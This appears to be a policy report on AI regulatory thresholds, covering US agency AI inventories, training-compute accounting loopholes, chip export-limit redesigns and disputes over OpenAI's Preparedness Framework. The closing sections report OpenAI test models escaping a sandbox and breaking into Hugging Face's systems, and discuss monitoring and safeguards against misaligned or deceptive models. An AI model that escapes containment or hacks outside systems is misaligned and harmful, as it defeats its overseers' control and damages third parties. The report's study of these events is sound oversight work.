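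Agencies have given similar tools different labels. ICE classified its résumé screener as high-impact, then retired it only weeks before OPM advised that such tools generally are not high-impact. Health and Human Services plans to use a tool to make "the first cut at scoring" essays for nursing scholarships, but does not list it even as presumed high-impact. The label depends on how an agency uses a tool, so two identical programs can properly receive different labels. Someone would have to compare what officials do with the scores to judge whether the different labels are justified here.

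### Audits and scores in other countries

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they had, rather than relying on what they had chosen to publish, and they reported 433. They had entered only about 5% of these in the public algorithm register. Registration was not yet a legal duty, so most of the missing entries reflect a gap in the rules or neglect rather than gaming, but the survey shows how little a voluntary register may reveal. The organisations had also not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and an agency that never assesses a system avoids having to classify it.

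Canada has tried to leave officials less room for interpretation. Since 2019, federal departments that automate administrative decisions have had to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four levels. A machine may make the decision alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

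Level III begins just above 50% of the maximum score. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for measures that reduce risk, the tool lowers the system's score by 15%. A system that scores 58% would drop to 49.3%, and the department could fully automate the decision. This is a good outcome if the measures actually reduce the risk that the rule targets. But the project team answers the questions itself, and a few generous answers could have the same effect on the score. A published questionnaire at least lets outsiders challenge a particular answer, which is harder with a two-sentence statement that AI is not a principal basis.

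### National-security exclusions

M-25-21 does not apply to AI in a "national security system". American law uses this term for systems that handle classified information, intelligence work, military command or weapons, but not for routine administration such as payroll. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the high-impact safeguards and the inventory, and the Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses. An official can therefore avoid the high-impact label if a system qualifies for one of these exclusions. The EU AI Act has a similar exclusion for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it still covers a system that the police also use for ordinary crime.

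Other rules apply to the excluded systems, including a Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons and ethics principles for the intelligence agencies. Inspectors general and congressional committees can examine classified uses, but they seldom publish what they find. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump dismissed three of its members.

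Agencies outside these exclusions can still withhold individual entries. According to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, the inventories leave out uses that agencies cannot make public, such as some for national security. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department acknowledges its 2025 list is incomplete for legal and policy reasons. In 2023 the department listed an FBI project using Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition software, but FedScoop found no such entry in the department's 2024 inventory. The public cannot tell from the lists whether the FBI dropped the project, renamed it or decided to keep it secret.

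## What training-compute counts include and leave out

Someone has to decide which operations count toward a threshold of 10^26, even though a number seems to leave less room for argument than a test such as whether an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision. Developers build a model in several stages, often with help from other models, so counting only the main stage can give a far lower total than counting everything.

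### The basic estimate

Language models learn from text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with P parameters and D training tokens, training compute C is therefore roughly:

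C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 4% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Suppose the developer then trains it further, perhaps on worked solutions to maths problems, using another 10^24 FLOP. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but together they total 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the EU to presume that the model poses systemic risk.

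The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give both this formula and a hardware-based method, in which the provider multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second also perform 9.6 × 10^24 operations if they run at 40% of that speed for 2.4 million seconds (just under 28 days). At 42%, they would pass the 10^25 threshold. The guidelines accept any method that the provider honestly believes to be accurate within 30%, so two careful engineers could put this model on opposite sides of the threshold.

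The formula works best for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula overstates their compute if P is the total parameter count. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discuss how hard it is to estimate compute for complex designs and see a need for standard methods.

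Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. One model in the Commission's guidelines has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while another has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model took more compute because it was trained on eleven times as many tokens.

### What a narrow count omits

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can make a model more capable without adding much to a narrow count of training compute. It estimates how much training compute each technique saves and proposes a way to count it. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote while the Biden order was in force, and they were largely concerned that the order left these techniques out or was unclear about them.

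The most common technique is further training, or fine-tuning. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original run, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Pistillo and Villalobos think regulators could not keep track of every small adjustment, so they propose that the United States count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, in one run or across several. They derive this figure from a published formula that relates compute to a model's prediction error. Under that formula, 14.4% more compute reduces the error by 2%, about the smallest improvement they can distinguish from chance.

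This test would miss the example above. The extra 10^24 FLOP is only 10.4% of the original 9.6 × 10^24, so it would not count, and the model would still be counted as below the threshold. The uncounted compute is small, because a model could exceed the threshold by at most 15% before the extra compute counted. But compute used late in training can improve a model much more than the same amount used at the start. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

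Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two similar ways of training a new model from an existing "teacher", and estimate that the new model can match its teacher with as little as a tenth of the compute. They suggest that a law could cover any model whose teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Alternatively, it could lower the threshold tenfold for all models made this way, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

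The factor of ten is a rough estimate. The cited savings range from 60% in one experiment to a factor of 50 in another. Some of the figures compare model sizes rather than training compute, and much of the evidence comes from models far smaller than today's. A rule that covered any student model trained from a covered teacher would not need such an estimate, but the regulator would have to know which teacher the developer had used.

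Developers can also expand a small trained model by adding untrained parameters. The larger model then learns faster than it would from scratch, which saved 20% to 76% of the compute in experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite. They would halve the threshold for expanded models, or cut it to a fifth to be cautious. But if the saving is only 20%, halving the threshold would bring in models weaker than those the law was meant to cover.

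Finally, a model can do more computation each time someone uses it, for instance by writing many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on each request can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute, and that the effect goes further in maths and coding. They would convert the extra computation into its training equivalent and add it to the count. By their figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 per request. If it used 10^14, it would count as a 10^26 model. (Their own example raises the figure to 10^15 but calls this three orders of magnitude, when it is four.)

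This last proposal loses one of the main advantages of training compute, which is that developers can estimate it before they start. A company can change the computation used per request after release, and anyone who downloads a model can set it themselves. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that their rule would be hard to enforce for maths and coding, where even fairly small models could qualify. They also think the cost of answering each request might discourage companies from using the technique to avoid a threshold.

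They propose no separate rules for synthetic data or discarded training runs, both of which can use a lot of compute. Synthetic data is material a model produces for training. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 200-billion-parameter model that writes 10 trillion tokens performs 4 × 10^24 operations. If the developer keeps only the best 1 trillion tokens and trains a model of the same size on them, that training takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the compute used to produce the data.

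Developers also spend heavily on experiments and on models they never release. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and would spend about $9 billion in 2025. It estimates that training Grok 4, one of the largest models of that period, cost around $500 million. A count limited to the final training run would therefore leave out most of what a leading company spends on computing for research and development.

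### Counting the project or the final run

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want regulators to count the whole project. They propose seven principles:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that go into developing the model, including teacher models, data preparation and discarded versions.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer got free from others.
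3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are not practical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set independent thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly.

The only public guidelines for counting training compute that Casper and colleagues knew of came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large technology companies, in May 2024. Both Casper and colleagues and the Forum would allow estimates. But Casper and colleagues say the Forum also wanted the calculation to depend on context, counted only end-to-end training, and left out recomputation and discarded branches of development. They think these exceptions would let developers leave much of their work out of the count.

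The Forum has a good case for excluding recomputation, in which chips repeat a calculation because storing the first result would take too much memory. This adds operations but does not make the model more capable. Its case for excluding discarded branches is weaker. A developer that trains five versions with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each and releases the best has used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to get that model, and the four rejected versions helped to make it good. Compute from a failed experiment is harder to assign if engineers use what they learned in ten later models, because counting it in full for each model would count it ten times. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear and rely on the itemised report to expose them.

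The first principle from Casper and colleagues would have changed the reported cost of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer put its direct training costs at under $6 million. According to Casper and colleagues, V3 learned partly from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, whose training was not included in that figure. Epoch AI records R1 as a further-trained version of V3, so each model contributed to the other and the two are hard to separate. DeepSeek was not gaming a threshold, because none depended on the $6 million figure, but a law that let developers count the same way would give them a reason to move work into the uncounted stages.

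The second and third principles create exceptions that developers could misuse. A company might publish a half-finished model, download it again as an "open resource" and start its compute count from zero. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the developer released in, for example, the six months before work on the new model began. The exception for risk reduction depends on a label that the developer chooses. Teaching a model to refuse criminal requests may qualify, but the same training run may also teach it to follow instructions better. Casper and colleagues would require a justification that an auditor could check. This makes relabelling harder, but the auditor must still judge what the training was for.

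### How the laws count

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. If the example model had used ten times as much compute at both stages, California would add 9.6 × 10^25 and 10^25 to get 1.06 × 10^26 operations, and would treat it as a frontier model. The law is less clear about what a second company must count when it slightly modifies someone else's model. On a broad reading, that company would have to count the original run as well as its own small change, which would make it a frontier developer.

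The clause does not mention teacher models. New York dropped the RAISE Act's distillation clause in the March 2026 amendments, which adopted California's language, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The amendments also removed a $100 million minimum for computing costs, so the act stopped covering some models and began covering others. Maldonado adds that the definition in Illinois's SB 315 matches California's.

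The loss of the distillation clause matters most when one company distils another's model, because a developer that distils its own frontier model is a frontier developer with or without the clause.

The EU's AI Act refers to "cumulative" computation, which under its preamble includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They treat everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's life, even after release. The provider in the example must therefore count 1.06 × 10^25 operations and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. All operations count equally, so the provider cannot lower the total by using lower-precision arithmetic.

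The Commission also counts the compute used to train any existing weights that go into a new model. If a provider merges two of its own models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the result counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although merging them takes almost no computation. For synthetic data, the provider must count the compute used to generate all of it, including discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible.

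The Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train a teacher model. Suppose a provider uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A student model with 100 billion parameters trains on these and 4 trillion other tokens, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission would count 5 × 10^24 FLOP for the student, half the threshold. Casper and colleagues would count 1.25 × 10^26, 25 times as much. The guidelines explicitly exclude the teacher's training, so a provider that reports the lower figure is following the rule. If the student turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can still designate it on other grounds.

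| What the developer did | Pistillo and Villalobos | Casper and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained its own model further | Count if above 15% of the original compute | Count, unless only to reduce risks | Count |
| Trained a teacher | Cover the student if the teacher is covered, or lower the threshold tenfold | Count | Leave out |
| Expanded its own smaller model | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth | Count | Count |
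| Generated private synthetic data | No separate rule | Count | Count, including discarded samples |
| Ran experiments that failed | No separate rule | Count if part of the project | Leave out if only people learned from them |
| Used more computation per request | Add the training equivalent | Leave out | Leave out |

The Commission applies a different test when another company modifies a model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. In the example, a third would be 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so an unrelated firm that added 10^24 FLOP would not become a provider, even though the same extra training by the original provider would put the model above the threshold.

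This difference could tempt a provider to have another company do the later stages. The guidelines partly prevent that by counting work done on the provider's behalf. When a customer adjusts a model through the provider's online service, the guidelines suggest that control of the weights may help decide whether the modification is the customer's or the provider's.

The Commission has a reasonable motive for leaving small modifiers alone, since thousands of firms adapt models and few could do a full risk assessment. It ties the test to the original model's training compute because the same amount of new data takes more operations on a larger model. It admits that few modifications currently reach a third of that compute and that the test is mainly for the future. It has also knowingly left a gap, since the test would not cover a modification that makes a model much more dangerous with 1% of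 the original compute.

### A better model with less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, although it was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search. Every earlier numbered GPT model had probably used more compute than the one before it.

According to Epoch AI, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for the first stage of training as for all later stages until September 2024, when new methods for training models to reason made the later stages far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on the first stage and $2 million on the rest could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on the first stage and still $2 million on the rest.

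In that illustration, the later stages use 10% as much compute as the first. The 15% test would probably leave them out, even though they let the developer cut first-stage compute by 90%. Pistillo and Villalobos took their figure from a formula about first-stage training, and it fits the new methods badly.

GPT-5 probably also fell below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, though this is less certain. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, and GPT-5 would be lower still. But Epoch AI inferred the GPT-4.5 figure from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the figure is too low by that much, GPT-4.5 used 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-5 could be on either side of the threshold.

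Nothing suggests OpenAI was trying to avoid a rule. SB 53 was not yet law, President Trump had revoked the Biden order, and both models were almost certainly above the EU's threshold. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models and was under pressure from competitors to release one quickly. So compute became a worse guide to capability without anyone gaming a threshold. A rule that penalised attempts to evade the threshold would not have helped, because OpenAI had good commercial reasons for what it did.

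Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Developers had been increasing the compute for later training stages so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and further growth would then require more compute overall.

### How many models will cross the thresholds

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper and budgets grow. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to have passed 10^25 FLOP and none was known to have passed 10^26, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. By mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that were probably below it but might have passed it. Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, had become the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass the American threshold of 10^26.

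| Forecast | Threshold | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | 10^26 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | 10^26 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 10^25 | 103 | | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 10^26 | 45 | | 148 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates from spending, chip prices, the length of training runs and the spread of compute across models. Its low scenario assumes that investment levels off once companies finish the computing clusters already under construction, while the high one assumes a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030. In a separate forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning also expect the number of newly covered models to grow each year.

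These figures come from early 2025, but Maldonado still relied on Epoch AI's projections in 2026 to argue that laws meant for a handful of models would soon cover a couple of hundred. The forecasts also depend on what counts as one model. Epoch AI includes only notable, publicly known models and does not count further-trained versions separately, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one. A regulator that required a report for every version would receive far more reports than the forecasts suggest.

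Kumar and Manning found that a moving threshold would keep the number of covered models steadier. If a law covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would bring in about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But the threshold would rise with the largest run, so the law would stop covering some models even though they were no less dangerous than before. Whether the law covered a developer would also depend on what its competitors had trained.

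### The case for a first filter

Outside verification is the weakest part of the case for compute, although Heim and Koessler, whom Casper and colleagues quote, give it as one reason to favour the measure. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from test scores, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which had taken 7.9 × 10^24. An outsider using that method would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold. To check a developer's figure, a regulator would need internal records or other evidence. Erben and colleagues discuss comparing different measurements, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

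Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter essay, objects more basically that companies try to reduce compute because it is a cost, whether or not a law gives them another reason. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow, so a rule based on a bank's size works against that aim. The essay cites a Cohere model that, a year after the original GPT-4, outperformed it with about one eighteenth as many parameters. It concludes that governments have two poor options. If they raise the threshold as the largest models grow, smaller companies will soon reach the same capabilities without supervision. If they leave it unchanged, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

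Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written later the same year, replies that a threshold only has to determine which models are tested. Developers would check every model above it for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and governments would restrict only the models that had such abilities. Without a threshold, every developer would have to run expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that could not plausibly be dangerous. The number of users is a poor substitute because nobody knows it until after release.

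This argument is convincing as long as new dangerous abilities appear first in models above the threshold. That was a reasonable assumption for Transformer to make in 2024, because the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 makes the assumption doubtful for a threshold of 10^26, but the evidence from 2025 still supports it for 10^25. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 and found that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than about three times that amount. Most of them would therefore fall between the European and American thresholds.

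A lower threshold works better as a filter but gives regulators more models to handle, perhaps 300 by the end of 2028. The EU limits this burden by letting providers rebut its presumption. The provider must supply evidence, such as test results, and must keep meeting its duties while the Commission considers the case. The American state laws don't allow rebuttal, so lowering their threshold to 10^25 would also impose duties on developers of models that had become ordinary.

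## How AI companies have acted at regulatory lines

The clearest record of an AI company designing products to fit a legal limit involves chips rather than models. Chip makers publish their chips' speeds, so anyone can check them against the limit, but few AI developers publish their training compute.

### Chips built to the export limits

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for exporting the most powerful AI chips to China, mainly to slow China's military use of AI. A chip needed a licence if it met both parts of a test:

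- Its processing performance was at least 4,800. This figure is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results, so slow connections hold up the work.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and it exchanges data at exactly 600 GB/s. It therefore needed an export licence. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 GB/s. The company told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". In 2023 it made the H800 from its newer H100 in the same way.

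| Chip | Processing performance | Speed between chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | About 2,000 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 400 | About 2,000 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 (for China) | About 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |

The H800 had more than three times the test's threshold for processing performance but did not need a licence. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. Its engineers had to arrange the training around the chips' slower connections, so the limit had some effect, but it did not stop them from training one of the best models of the time.

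This was gaming by redesign, although Nvidia did it openly and legally. BIS had chosen to require both parts of the test, so Nvidia could reasonably have thought the government accepted fast chips with slow connections. But BIS rewrote the test after a year, which suggests it thought most of the risk remained.

Under the October 2023 version, any chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more now came under the controls, regardless of the speed between chips. This brought in the A800 and H800. BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It was worried that buyers would replace one large chip with many small ones, which is a form of splitting. The controls applied to data-centre chips with a processing performance between 2,400 and 4,800 if their density was at least 1.6, and to those between 1,600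 and 2,400 if it was at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a processing performance of 2,368, 1.3% below 2,400. Its area was about 814 square millimetres, so its density was 2.9. A chip with that density would have come under the controls if its processing performance had reached 2,400.

Under the new test, only the 4,800 threshold also applied to chips that the maker had not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scored about 5,285. The 4090 D, which Nvidia launched in China at the end of 2023, had 11% fewer processing cores and scored about 4,700. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had already warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off and it could still do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

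The H20 is harder to judge than the A800. It had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, which made it much worse for training large models, as the government wanted. But it had faster memory than the H100 and equally fast connections. When a model answers users' requests, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed, so the H20 was good at running trained models. Nvidia clearly designed the chip to fit the formula. The chip did reduce the risk that BIS had measured, but the rule left a gap because BIS had not measured memory speed.

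In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence after all, and applied the same requirement to any chip that matched its memory speed or the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia lost $4.5 billion on inventory and orders. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers.

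BIS turned that decision into a rule in January 2026, saying it would consider applications case by case for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s, and has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20 that the government had stopped nine months earlier. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s, also fits just inside both limits. Both chips were on sale before BIS wrote the rule, so no one had redesigned them to fit it.

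Companies also have less reason to design chips that fall below the 2026 limits, because those chips still need a licence, which chips below the 2022 limits did not. The exporter must have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, and may not send China more than half as much processing performance as it sells to American customers.

### A model that was "not a frontier model"

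AI developers usually publish a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

Commentary on the release offered support for either side. Willison (2025) reported in *GPT-4.1* that the new models scored higher on coding benchmarks than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model. However, Interconnects' *OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and separating the API from ChatGPT* said that none of OpenAI's latest releases was "particularly frontier-shifting", because other models offered comparable performance for the money.

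According to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, OpenAI later defended the label by pointing out that GPT-4.1 had no new kinds of input or output, such as images or sound, and no new ways for people to interact with it. This is a weak reason to skip a safety report, because a model that writes better code may also be more useful to a hacker, even if people use it the same way as the previous one.

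The statement is better described as a disagreement over an undefined word than as gaming of a legal rule, because California's SB 53 was still five months from signature and no American law required a safety report. It still shows how little effort relabelling can take, since one sentence to a journalist was enough to justify leaving out a report.

A legal definition might not have helped. GPT-4.1 would probably have fallen outside SB 53. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, but Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had no OpenAI model clearly above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. In that case, OpenAI could have given the same answer and cited the law's definition to support it.

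### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

Large frontier developers write the risk frameworks that SB 53 obliges them to follow, so they also decide where most of the lines are.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates models' dangerous abilities as High or Critical in several areas, including cybersecurity. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards this rating required.

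The dispute concerns a table in the framework. In the safeguards column, one entry for High cybersecurity requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These protect against a model that deceives or works against its developer while the company's own staff are using it. The entry does not mention autonomy. The phrase "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the next column, which describes the risks. It is a condition under which a model that can get round technical controls could threaten OpenAI's ability to manage other risks.

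In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording about when certain safeguards were required was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require them only for models that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy, so it concluded that the safeguards were not necessary.

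The risk column gives this reading some support. If the danger arises only when a model has both abilities, it makes sense to require the safeguard only then. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Other parts of the framework support his view.

A second table deals with long-range autonomy. If a model has this ability and is High in any area, OpenAI must produce a report on safeguards against misalignment. If the cybersecurity entry also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to this requirement, and lawyers usually avoid a reading that makes part of a text pointless. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary published in April 2025, ten months before anyone had a stake in the answer, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

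The two abilities also overlap. A model can be High in cybersecurity because it automates complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and the framework's example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack carried out without human direction. A model that is High for this reason would seem to have long-range autonomy almost by definition. A model could also be High because it automates the discovery of software flaws, which need not involve much autonomy, but OpenAI said it could not rule out either kind of automation.

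OpenAI also used opposite burdens of proof for cybersecurity and autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. It treated autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it, while admitting that it lacked robust tests and relied on substitutes. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards under its own reading.

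The evidence on the model's long-range autonomy is mixed. The system card describes signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that an outside company, Irregular, tested it on. OpenAI said its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgment that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

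OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model, but only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use. It was therefore not ready to meet the reporting requirement, which did not apply under its reading of the framework.

The Midas Project has the better reading of the text, but this does not prove that OpenAI was gaming its framework, because people who write rules often leave out a condition that seems obvious to them. On the public record, the timing and convenience of OpenAI's explanation make gaming a serious possibility. Drafts and messages from early 2025 could show which happened, but only an investigator with a subpoena could settle it. If the drafters discussed autonomy as a condition, this was an honest disagreement about poor wording, but if the condition first appeared when GPT-5.3-Codex was nearly ready, it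 was gaming.

Under SB 53, an honest misreading could still be a violation. The law, as reproduced by AGORA, excuses a false statement about compliance if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but it contains no such exception for the duty to comply. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

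OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute simply by adding the autonomy condition to its framework before the release and defending it openly. Under the law, a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

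### What happened after the Codex dispute

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Johnston argued that the models "clearly" had long-range autonomy, because they had operated by themselves for days, and asked where the safeguards were now. The incident does not show that the much earlier GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability, but it does mean that OpenAI could no longer use the February argument for its newest models.

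A second dispute was over whether the July models had reached the framework's Critical rating. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that rating until it had specified strong enough safeguards. Several safety experts thought the models had reached it, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*. But one route to the rating requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston accepted that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the flaws in this case were serious enough. OpenAI did not answer the question directly.

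OpenAI did act on the next model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it said that a coming model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned run of that kind on hold and tightened its monitoring, which now used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also said it would revise the framework.

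This is the best example here of a rule changing behaviour as intended. OpenAI chose the stricter category on preliminary evidence and accepted delays and costs. It did so a month after a public scandal, so the framework may not be the only reason. The company also slowed development but did not halt it completely. Whether that satisfied its promise depends on whether the new safeguards met a standard that OpenAI itself sets.

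In September the Midas Project alleged another violation of SB 53, saying that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments by the day it releases a new frontier model. If OpenAI published nothing that qualifies, it failed to comply with the law rather than gaming it by changing a label or design.

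The allegation raises the question of which document binds the company. Besides the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A developer with two frameworks could argue that SB 53 obliges it to follow only one of them. Regulators could prevent this by making each developer identify in advance which one applies.

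### An incident outside SB 53's definition

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Most people would probably call it a critical safety incident when an AI company's models attack another company. But the state said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

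| Kind of incident | Why the intrusion did not clearly qualify |
|---|---|
| Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm | The law defines such a risk as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
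| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The law leaves out evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour, and escaping a test environment is not necessarily deception |

Only the fourth kind is open to argument. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the text excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. So the exclusion may not apply, but someone would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and had not merely broken out.

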